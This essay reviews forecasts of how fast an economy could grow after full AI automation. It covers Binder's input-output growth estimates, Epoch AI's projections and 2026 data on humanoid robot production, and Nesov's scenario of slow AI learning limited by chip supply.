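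Using American data doesn't affect the result much. A coarser calculation for eighteen OECD countries gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. The average is 0.54, the same as the US figure from the coarser data. The comparison doesn't include China, the largest manufacturing country.

### Ore, fuel, delays and saving

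These rates assume that raw materials stay as easy to extract as they are now, that new factories work immediately, and that nobody consumes the extra output. Binder relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table includes the adjustments from the rows above it, and doubling times are in brackets.

| Included in the calculation | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
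|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Delays before new capital works | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Poorer metal ores do little to slow growth at first. When the metal content of an ore halves, a mine must process about twice as much rock. Copper is the most serious case among the bulk metals, because the ore mined in 1900 held about 2% copper and today's holds about 0.5%. In an economy ten times today's size, each ton of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But mining is a small part of the supply chain, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

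That estimate covers only a tenfold expansion, or a little over three doublings. People have mined about 800 million tons of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. If industry kept using copper as it does today, a thousandfold expansion would take about 800 billion tons, more than a hundred times the estimated total resource. Growth on that scale would need different materials, so a calculation based on today's methods can't show how fast it would happen.

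Oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, roughly as much as people have already extracted. Building the capital for an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and building it for an economy five times today's size would take more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last even longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

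Giving up fossil fuels slows growth more than the table suggests. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the energy, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 at the costs projected for 2030, and to 0.37 at 2023 costs. With nuclear power, it would be about 0.50. These figures don't include construction delays. Four hours of storage also wouldn't last through a night, so a grid that relied on solar would need more batteries or another power source. Binder accepts that, at today's costs, an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. The one-year figure therefore depends on continuing to burn fossil fuels or on making clean energy cheaper.

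Delays slow growth because capital still under construction produces nothing. The table is based on an average delay of one month for new equipment and six months for new buildings. Materials arrive throughout a building project, so their average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay corresponds to a project of about a year. If the average delay were two years for buildings and zero for equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

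Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder estimates it with the Ramsey model, a standard economic model for weighing consumption now against consumption later. Growth in that model is (g − ρ) ÷ η, where g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table's last row matches a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. Estimates of η usually range from about 1 to 2.

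Competition might push saving higher than that. If two countries start at the same size with a von Neumann rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have twice the output of the second after two years. Military planners would be unlikely to ignore that gap. But the input-output tables contain no evidence about how governments would behave.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

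Today's economy has the wrong proportions for this kind of growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, compared with 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The economy can't double every year until those industries have grown.

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the delay. Suppose investors put a share s of the existing economy's output Y into a new, fully automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at rate g, and the outside investment adds sY each year:

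dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from zero, the automated capital after t years is:

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, this happens when K = vY. Substituting that into the equation gives:

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

The United States puts about 13% of GDP into structures, equipment and housing, so 13% is a rough upper limit for s. With g at 0.6 and v at 3, which is about the US ratio, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, the doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder's rounded figures are five and twelve years.

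Investment in the second case is 130 times smaller, but the doubling takes less than three times as long because the investment share is inside a logarithm. A sector that starts half as large needs only one more doubling to catch up, so halving the share delays the result by at most one of the new sector's doubling times, or about fourteen months. The growth rate matters much more. If g fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the first doubling would take 6.9 years with investment of 13% of GDP and nearly 23 years with 0.1%.

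Setting v, the ratio of capital to annual output, at 3 makes the calculated times too long. At that ratio, a dollar of capital produces only 33 cents of output a year, which couldn't support a growth rate of 0.6. The ratio of 3 describes today's economy, which has a lot of capital in housing and other things that produce little industrial output. A sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate g must produce at least g times its capital each year, so it could match the old economy's output with less capital. With that correction, the times fall to 3.6 and 11.5 years.

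The assumption that the old economy keeps producing the same amount, by contrast, makes the estimate too short. Most of today's investment replaces things that wear out, so the old factories and houses would decay if investors diverted all of it. Diverting 5% of GDP would be more realistic, and with v at 3 the formula then gives six years.

### The transition industry by industry

The simple formula treats capital as a single substance that any industry can use. A more detailed model follows 71 groups of industries, each limited by the equipment it already has. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, and household consumption stays at today's level. The planner's exact goal matters little because of the turnpike theorem. Whatever the planner wants in the distant future, the best plan is to move quickly to the mix of production that grows fastest, keep that mix for most of the time,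 and switch to the desired products near the end.

Energy is the best single measure of progress in this model, because everything else needs it. The table shows how many years after full automation the output of utilities reaches each multiple of today's level:

| Scenario | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robot and computing costs, equipment used as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
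| Robot and computing costs, round-the-clock use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start out small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes longer because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output elsewhere to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce.

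The two-sector economy has the same problem if it starts with the wrong mix. Suppose 300 of its 400 machines are in steel mills and can't move. If every new machine goes to the machine shops, the shops take about 2.2 years to catch up, and steel output doesn't grow during that time. After that, everything grows at 0.7 a year. Steel output first doubles about 3.3 years after the start and doubles again a year later. A one-year doubling time can therefore be correct even though the first doubling takes more than three years.

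Construction delays push the round-the-clock result from 2.4 years to about four. The next table adds limits on saving. It shows the years until energy output reaches two and then four times today's level:

| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

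Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machinery and buildings can't expand fast enough to use the money. Saving matters more later, once those industries are large. An economy that invests 30% of its output and waits a year for new capital takes more than ten years to quadruple its energy output, so growth in this model can be slow even with every job automated.

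The model also weakens the argument in *AI 2027* that relies on converting existing factories. Scrapping or repurposing existing capital brings the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most, even with unrealistically little waste. Most of the capital that growth doesn't need is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people are still using much of the rest. Converted car plants could still help to make the first robots. The number of robots passes twenty million around the fourth year in the model, and reaches about that level a little over two years after superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Making robots is not the main constraint in either case, and more robots wouldn't remove the need for more power stations.

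### Where the estimate is too fast

The largest assumption is that full automation exists on the first day. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because remote jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through robots, so the hardware for skilled physical work exists.

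Those examples show that a well-controlled machine can do such work. But a mine or foundry would still need a machine for every job, and time to install and test each one. Automated construction would probably also be slower at first than the model assumes, while the robots and their managers were still learning.

Binder answers that the spread of AGI through industry would cause only a delay, and that a few years of diffusion are a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable for estimating the calendar date of an industrial explosion, but it doesn't help estimate how long the process takes after AGI. If the first doubling takes four years and installing the technology takes another three, the forecast rises from four years to seven.

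The model can't show how likely full automation is, either. Binder points out that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than industrial capacity. The blogger Vasco Grilo, introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It defined explosive growth as world output more than 30% above its previous peak within a year, and warned that such predictions apply economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

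The imaginary planner also makes the transition too fast. It knows exactly how much machinery, steel and power the economy will need years ahead, and it finds the quickest route the model's limits allow. Real companies would have to guess. Some would build too many robot factories and too few transformers, and others would wait to see whether the boom lasted. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction, which would bring idle factories back into use. Prices would correct many of the mistakes, but only after companies had made them. Under the same assumptions about technology and saving, a market could at best match the planner's time.

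Broad industry groups could hide a shortage too. The transition model uses 71 groups because the calculation is too slow with 398. It treats each group as making a single product, so spare capacity for ordinary electronics counts the same as capacity for the most advanced chips, whose supply could be much harder to expand. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. Each industry's payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow. If an essential component has a long payback time but belongs to a group with a short average, the model will miss that limit.

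Grouping industries can also make the estimate too slow, as it does for the steady growth rate, because averaging hides the fast industries as well as the slow ones. For round-the-clock operation, the 71-group model gives a rate of 0.71, compared with 0.79 from the detailed tables. Neither figure shows whether a shortage of one particular machine or material would delay growth in the early years.

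### Who would want so much output

Companies today make things because someone ultimately wants to buy them. If people stay in control, it isn't obvious why they would want an economy that doubles every year, since each person needs only so many cars and other goods.

Binder replies that people are a long way from having enough. Giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new goods that cheap production would make possible. Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, so this demand could justify the first several years of growth but not a thousandfold expansion.

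If robots replaced most workers, many people would lose their wages just as the boom was pushing up the price of energy and materials. They would need income from investments or the state to afford the goods they wanted. Without it, factories could still sell to other factories, because an expanding economy needs steel and machines even if consumers buy less. But investors fund that expansion in the hope of an eventual return.

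Binder, like Kokotajlo, relies on competition between countries to explain growth beyond what consumers want. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, discusses the claim that competition would make restraint unstable. The same reasoning applies to regulation, since if one country bans the robots, its rivals will be tempted to build them and take the profits. Competition is a plausible motive for several more doublings, but it is weaker if rival governments can check on each other and agree to stop, or if one country gets so far ahead that it has no close rival.

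### Where the estimate is too slow

The calculation also leaves out ways for production to become faster. The largest is that an automated economy would replace methods designed around human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for this, while still using only technology that exists or once existed. Its central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or one doubling every four to eight months.

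Some of the gain comes from removing things that only people need. A mining company with no human staff doesn't need offices, payroll systems or cabs in its trucks. With construction times cut to the fastest achieved so far, removing such costs alone brings the growth rate to 0.88. Binder is most confident about this change. Better management would add less. The top tenth of plants already get about 50% more from their inputs than average plants do, but AI could probably close only about a third of that gap.

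Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. Today a machine that lasts thirty years is a good investment because the cost of tying up money is low. In an economy that doubles every year, that machine would be a tiny part of the total stock for nearly all of its working life. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner would leave more resources for growth now. Engineers haven't worked out how far each type of equipment could be changed in this way, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

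Old factories would sometimes be better than new ones. The von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced expensive workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but also the amount of capital behind each unit of output. If a robot and its computing cost about 8% of a worker's current wage, it makes sense to return to methods that use more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could then be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five. When the model can use methods from five different years for goods that have changed little, and the other improvements also apply, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

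Construction delays reduce these gains, and they reduce growth by a larger share when the economy could otherwise grow faster. Suppose a unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes L years to start work. The growth rate g then solves g = k e^(−gL). With a half-year delay, doubling k from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth by only about 65%, from 0.59 to 0.98.

Faster methods would shorten the first doubling as well as the later ones. In the simple formula, with 13% of GDP invested and v still at 3, raising g from 0.6 to 1.2 cuts the first doubling from 4.5 years to 2.8. The transition would also start further along if companies had already invested heavily in robots, power and machinery before AGI arrived. But the new methods can't help until someone has built the first plants that use them, and today's factories would have to make the equipment for those plants.

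## How fast today's factories could build robots

In Binder's model, robots are plentiful within a few years, but the model averages the makers of robot parts into much larger industries. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looks directly at robot factories and their suppliers. It supposes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand for them is nearly unlimited. Human managers and engineers run the expansion, and the paper mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. It therefore estimates how far ordinary industry could get before any feedback loop took hold. Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after the jump in demand.

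### Current production

In 2025, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the number of humanoids kept doubling every six months, there would be about 75 million by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and that kind of demand won't grow indefinitely. But manufacturers have had little reason so far to invest in automated production lines, so they could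 still improve production if demand becomes serious.

Four-legged robots are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese companies sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90% below the price charged by the American maker Boston Dynamics. In the older market for robotic arms, growth slowed, then picked up again in the 2010s when China expanded its factories.

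### What sudden demand did to production

Denain and Rivière looked at weapons and war materials to estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand. The table shows how many times larger production was each year than the year before. The last column is the growth after the rise in demand divided by the growth before it.

| Product | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
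| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber and drones. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and needed four years to build up, even with huge government funding. Drone makers began in small workshops, without conventional factories, and grew to make more than two million drones a year.

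The next step is to multiply each robot type's current annual growth factor by the wartime speedup. A product that grows by a factor of *m* each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *m* months. Quadrupeds grow 2.3-fold a year, so a speedup of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise their growth factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, and they would double every five to seven months. The published range is five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

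Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time for humanoid production first lengthens to nine months, and that production is about 200,000 a year when the shock arrives at the end of 2027. At that doubling time, production grows 2.5-fold a year, and the wartime speedup raises this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, production would be 44 to 170 times larger, or roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year. They give a range of 10 to 30 million.

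This estimate assumes that a shock multiplies whatever growth came before it, and six cases are too few to establish that. Humanoid production was already growing unusually fast, so the assumption greatly raises the estimate. If humanoid production instead grew at the rates that plane and tank production reached, output would be 1.4 to 18 million a year.

War also differs from a commercial boom. Governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make, as the United States did with its car factories, but they might not do that for robots. Wartime production collapsed once the orders stopped, and suppliers who expect the same with robots may build fewer plants than current demand would justify. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have more money to spend on each obstacle. Denain and Rivière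 say it is unclear whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### New factories and converted ones

However high the demand for robots, new factories take time to build. In China, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine is realistic if money isn't a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more. Besides the construction itself, engineers have to install and test precision equipment, develop the production process and train people to run it.

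Some Chinese companies already claim to be faster. The components supplier Lingyi iTech opened a robot plant in Beijing in May 2026, four months after planning began, according to an executive quoted in Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). But the plant's first phase is meant to make only 10,000 robots a year, and the company wants to reach 500,000 by 2030.

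Converting a car plant saves the most time in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in the United States would take six to ten months, based on cases such as Ford's Louisville plant, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, provides a test of this estimate. Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and cleared the old line in 46 days. In October, it announced the first production-quality Optimus humanoids from the new line, which is designed to build a million a year, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. The conversion therefore took between five and six months, slightly less than Epoch's range.

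Full output will take much longer. Elon Musk is aiming for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Even if Tesla meets that target, it will be about twenty months after the last cars left the line. Musk's earlier targets were too optimistic. In January 2025, he said Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, as Electrek reported.

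In August, Tesla's Fremont factory was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, roughly ten times as many as in the spring. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that suppliers couldn't maintain quality at that volume and that parts didn't line up during assembly. Musk had warned investors about this on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call. He said that car companies can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but nearly every part of Optimus is new, so Tesla has had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself. This weakens the argument in *AI 2027* that robots and cars need much the same components.

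Tesla's delay is partly due to an unfinished design. Epoch's thought experiment starts with robots that already work, so manufacturers would have less to redesign. They would still need to find suppliers and get a new line running smoothly, and a conversion time of six to ten months includes little of that work.

### Floor space and workers

Denain and Rivière estimate how many factories the world would need by starting with RoboFab, a plant in Oregon owned by the robot maker Agility. The plant has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a typical car factory. At RoboFab's assumed rate, building 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

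RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on a target far above the plant's current output. The similar figure for car factories is better evidence because those factories already run at full scale.

Building twenty such plants would take around 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The estimate for running them may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same ratio of workers to floor space across 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but the paper doesn't estimate how many fewer. Even 800,000 is small compared with the world's manufacturing workforce, and most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction.

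### Gears for the joints

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring wouldn't run short either. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints.

A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer uses gears to trade speed for force, so that a light motor can lift a heavy limb. In a humanoid's arms, the motor typically turns 50 to 160 times for each turn of the joint, compared with 5 to 10 times in the legs, according to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint gets a hundred times the motor's turning force, minus losses to friction.

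The gears in a robot's joints have to fit together very closely. If a shoulder joint has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by more than a millimetre. Manufacturers therefore make the gears to tolerances of micrometres, which few factories are equipped to do.

Humanoids use three main kinds of reducer. Dividing the world's yearly output by the number in each robot gives the most humanoids that today's suppliers could support:

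| Reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The ceiling is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times the 2025 total. In practice it is lower, because this figure assumes humanoids get every reducer, and industrial robot arms and other machines need them too. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short next, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, followed by a type of screw used in robot limbs at 1.5 million.

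These figures assume a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus has dozens of motorised joints in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that designs like it could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers had to be strain wave gears, today's supply would cover only about 200,000 robots a year. Finger gears are also much smaller than the rest, so existing factories may not be able to make them. Denain and Rivière point out that early jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and that good software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do precise work.

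Reducer factories are easier to expand than chip factories because they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock. With one, they think it could grow ten- to thirtyfold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Their list doesn't cover every shortage. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Optimus's unsolved problems include Chinese restrictions on exports of rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors. Such a shortage depends on politics, and more factories in the importing country wouldn't fix it.

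### Three years after the shock

If demand jumps at the end of 2027, manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière then expect these yearly rates:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Possible only if nearly everything goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
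| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid range is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because it allows for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers. Manufacturers could scale up drone production faster because drones need neither precision gears nor specially built plants.

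*AI 2027* projects production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, only one year after superintelligence. Denain and Rivière would consider that rate ambitious even after three years. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to 12 million within twelve months means doubling about every two months, and even a Chinese factory started on the first day would take at least six months to open. The scenario includes help that Epoch leaves out, such as superintelligent managers and robots that build factories. It also counts vehicles and mining machines as robots, many of which need fewer precision joints than humanoids. If most of the million were humanoids, though, AI would have to speed up gear-making as much as assembly. Binder's slower forecast, a total of about twenty million robots around the fourth year, is much closer to Epoch's plausible range.

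Todd (2025) gives a still larger estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggesting that converting existing industry, mainly car plants, could bring production to a billion robots a year within about five years. Todd bases this on the amount of material that car factories process. At six planetary reducers per robot, a billion robots would need six billion reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now, so designers would have to use far fewer in each robot.

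Todd's cost figures better support the idea that demand would be huge. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as it did for solar panels, a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings. Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, cut the average price of its humanoids by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $23,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

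### Humanoid production in 2026

Production has kept growing fast since Epoch published its report in April, but estimates vary widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) put the total at 19,100. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reported a Chinese industry committee's claim of over 40,000 for China alone. These sources may define humanoids differently. Counterpoint's count, for example, includes a manufacturer whose two-armed robots roll on wheels.

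Counterpoint's series is the easiest to compare with Epoch's, because both start from about 16,000 robots in 2025. At least 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of around seven months. Production could then slow to doubling every ten months and still reach Epoch's assumed 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

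Market forecasts that assume no sudden jump in demand range from about 510,000 humanoids a year in 2030, according to the research firm IDC (2026), to 1.2 million, according to Bank of America. Epoch's lowest range for 2030, 1.5 to 3 million, is not far above Bank of America's forecast.

Few of the new robots work in factories. Counterpoint found that in the first half of 2026, 34% went to entertainment and performances, 27% to research and collecting training data, and 19% to serving or guiding customers. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode reports that more than 70% go to "industrial and commercial" uses, a category broad enough to include robots in shops and theme parks. Tesla keeps most of the robots it makes for testing and training.

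Demand currently limits production more than factory capacity does. A Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times found that Chinese manufacturers could already make more humanoids than customers wanted, and that government bodies in China had spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in six months. Some of the capacity that Epoch expects companies to build after a shock may therefore already exist, at least in China. The United States would start much further behind. It banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026, when Chinese companies were making about 97% of the world's supply.

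## A twenty-year path: slow-learning AI and limited chip supply

Few humanoid robots work in factories because they can't yet do enough of the work there. How soon that changes depends on how quickly AI can learn new skills. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 post by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which AI learns them slowly. In this scenario, AI companies automate their research with today's methods, and nobody invents a fundamentally better one.

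In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives first and then directs the industrial build-up. Nesov reverses the order. In his scenario, fairly ordinary AGI builds robots, and the robots build far more computing power, which makes superintelligence possible.

### Why the AI would learn slowly

Nesov estimates that language models think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person. But they gain deep new skills only in training, when a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Those numbers stay fixed after release. A model can read about a discovery and use it for the rest of a task, but this learning is shallow, just as reading a chess manual won't make a weak player strong.

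Developers teach deep skills mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks that a computer can grade, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. In a scenario from *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, AI takes over this whole process. It identifies what the current model does badly, writes suitable tasks and graders, and trains the next model on them. Nesov estimates that three months of work on one gigawatt of chips would cost about $3 billion and cover a billion different tasks, with sixteen attempts at each.

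Such a system could eventually learn almost any job, so Nesov counts it as AGI. But each round takes weeks to months, and removing people from the process saves little time, because most of that time goes to training. Smaller models would train faster, but Nesov thinks only the largest will be good enough to run the process. Chips designed to generate text faster wouldn't speed this up, because training still needs the same number of calculations.

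The delay adds up when inventions build on one another. Suppose a better kind of AI requires twenty more discoveries, and a model has to learn each one before it can make the next. With a new model every two months, all twenty would take more than three years, even if the thinking in between took only minutes. Nesov expects that a thousand times as much computing power would make each round a thousand times shorter, or about an hour and a half. All twenty rounds would then take little more than a day.

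That speedup is probably too high. Training consists of many small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before, so beyond some point extra chips can't make it faster. Extra chips could train many models at the same time, which would help AI explore more ideas but wouldn't shorten the time needed for twenty training runs done one after another.

AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against slow learning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. A round of training takes much longer than that. Nesov accepts that models may take larger single steps than clever people do, and doubts only that the steps will accumulate. But a long proof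 is a chain of intermediate results, so a model with fixed parameters can evidently build on its own work for days. It is much less clear whether it could do so for years on problems where each answer comes from a physical experiment.

The slow scenario would end with continual learning, in which a model updates its own parameters as it works without damaging what it already knows. In 2026, AI companies were rumoured to be close to releasing something under that name, but Nesov guesses that it will mostly let models process more text at once. Continual learning through parameter updates is an old research problem, and Nesov thinks it could plausibly stay unsolved for another fifteen years.

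### What fills the twenty years

| Stage | Length | Finished by | Nesov's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research becomes automatic | – | 2028–2032 | The largest models will be just capable enough |
| Robots become generally useful | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 | AI needs many rounds of training to learn the engineering |
| Industry converts to making robots | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 | The computing industry needed 5–6 years for a similar change |
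| Robot industry multiplies computing production by 1,000 | about 10 years | 2044–2050 | Ten doublings of a year each |

The first three stages end when robot-run industry can produce as much computing power as human industry does. The ten doublings after that take more than half of the total time. Nesov assumes the one-year doubling time rather than calculating it. Binder's model suggests that each doubling might take two years once people consume some of the output. In that case, the last stage would end between 2054 and 2059.

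Nesov offers these dates as an upper bound on how long superintelligence could take if no breakthrough came sooner. Nesov gives a 50% chance that a breakthrough comes by 2032 and sets off a burst of AI progress through better software alone. Otherwise, faster model-building should produce the breakthrough by 2040–2045, and almost certainly by 2050. In the comments, Nesov allows until 2060, barring a ban or some other disruption.

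Nesov's post doesn't contradict the fast forecasts. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027, but sets a fairly low bar for it, counting any AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Giving even odds of a breakthrough by 2032 differs from Patel's forecast mainly in confidence. If the breakthrough came early, Nesov's industrial dates would no longer apply, and the post gives no others.

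Readers also questioned the robot stages. One expects mass production to begin before robots are profitable, because investors and governments already invest heavily in industries they think will matter later. Another cites optimistic projections of a $2.5 trillion robot industry by 2035. Nesov's forecast is close to that, with robot production matching today's car industry, which earns $2–3 trillion a year, between 2034 and 2039. Nesov replies that AI data centres existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them reached a trillion dollars a year only several years after ChatGPT had shown that it could make money.

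### The machines that print chips

The slow path also depends on computing power no longer growing quickly. Otherwise, companies could build models faster just by buying more chips, even without robots to make the chips.

Nesov first predicted a slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), but there the expected limit was money. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy was growing only 1.4-fold. Rising budgets made up the difference. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. On the same trend, it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought companies couldn't pay unless AI became a transformative commercial success. Without larger budgets, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth in computing power expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another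 22 years.

By 2026, Nesov's reason was a shortage of chipmaking machines. Chipmakers create circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. AI chips already take up most of the advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so AI can't grow much further by taking capacity from other products.

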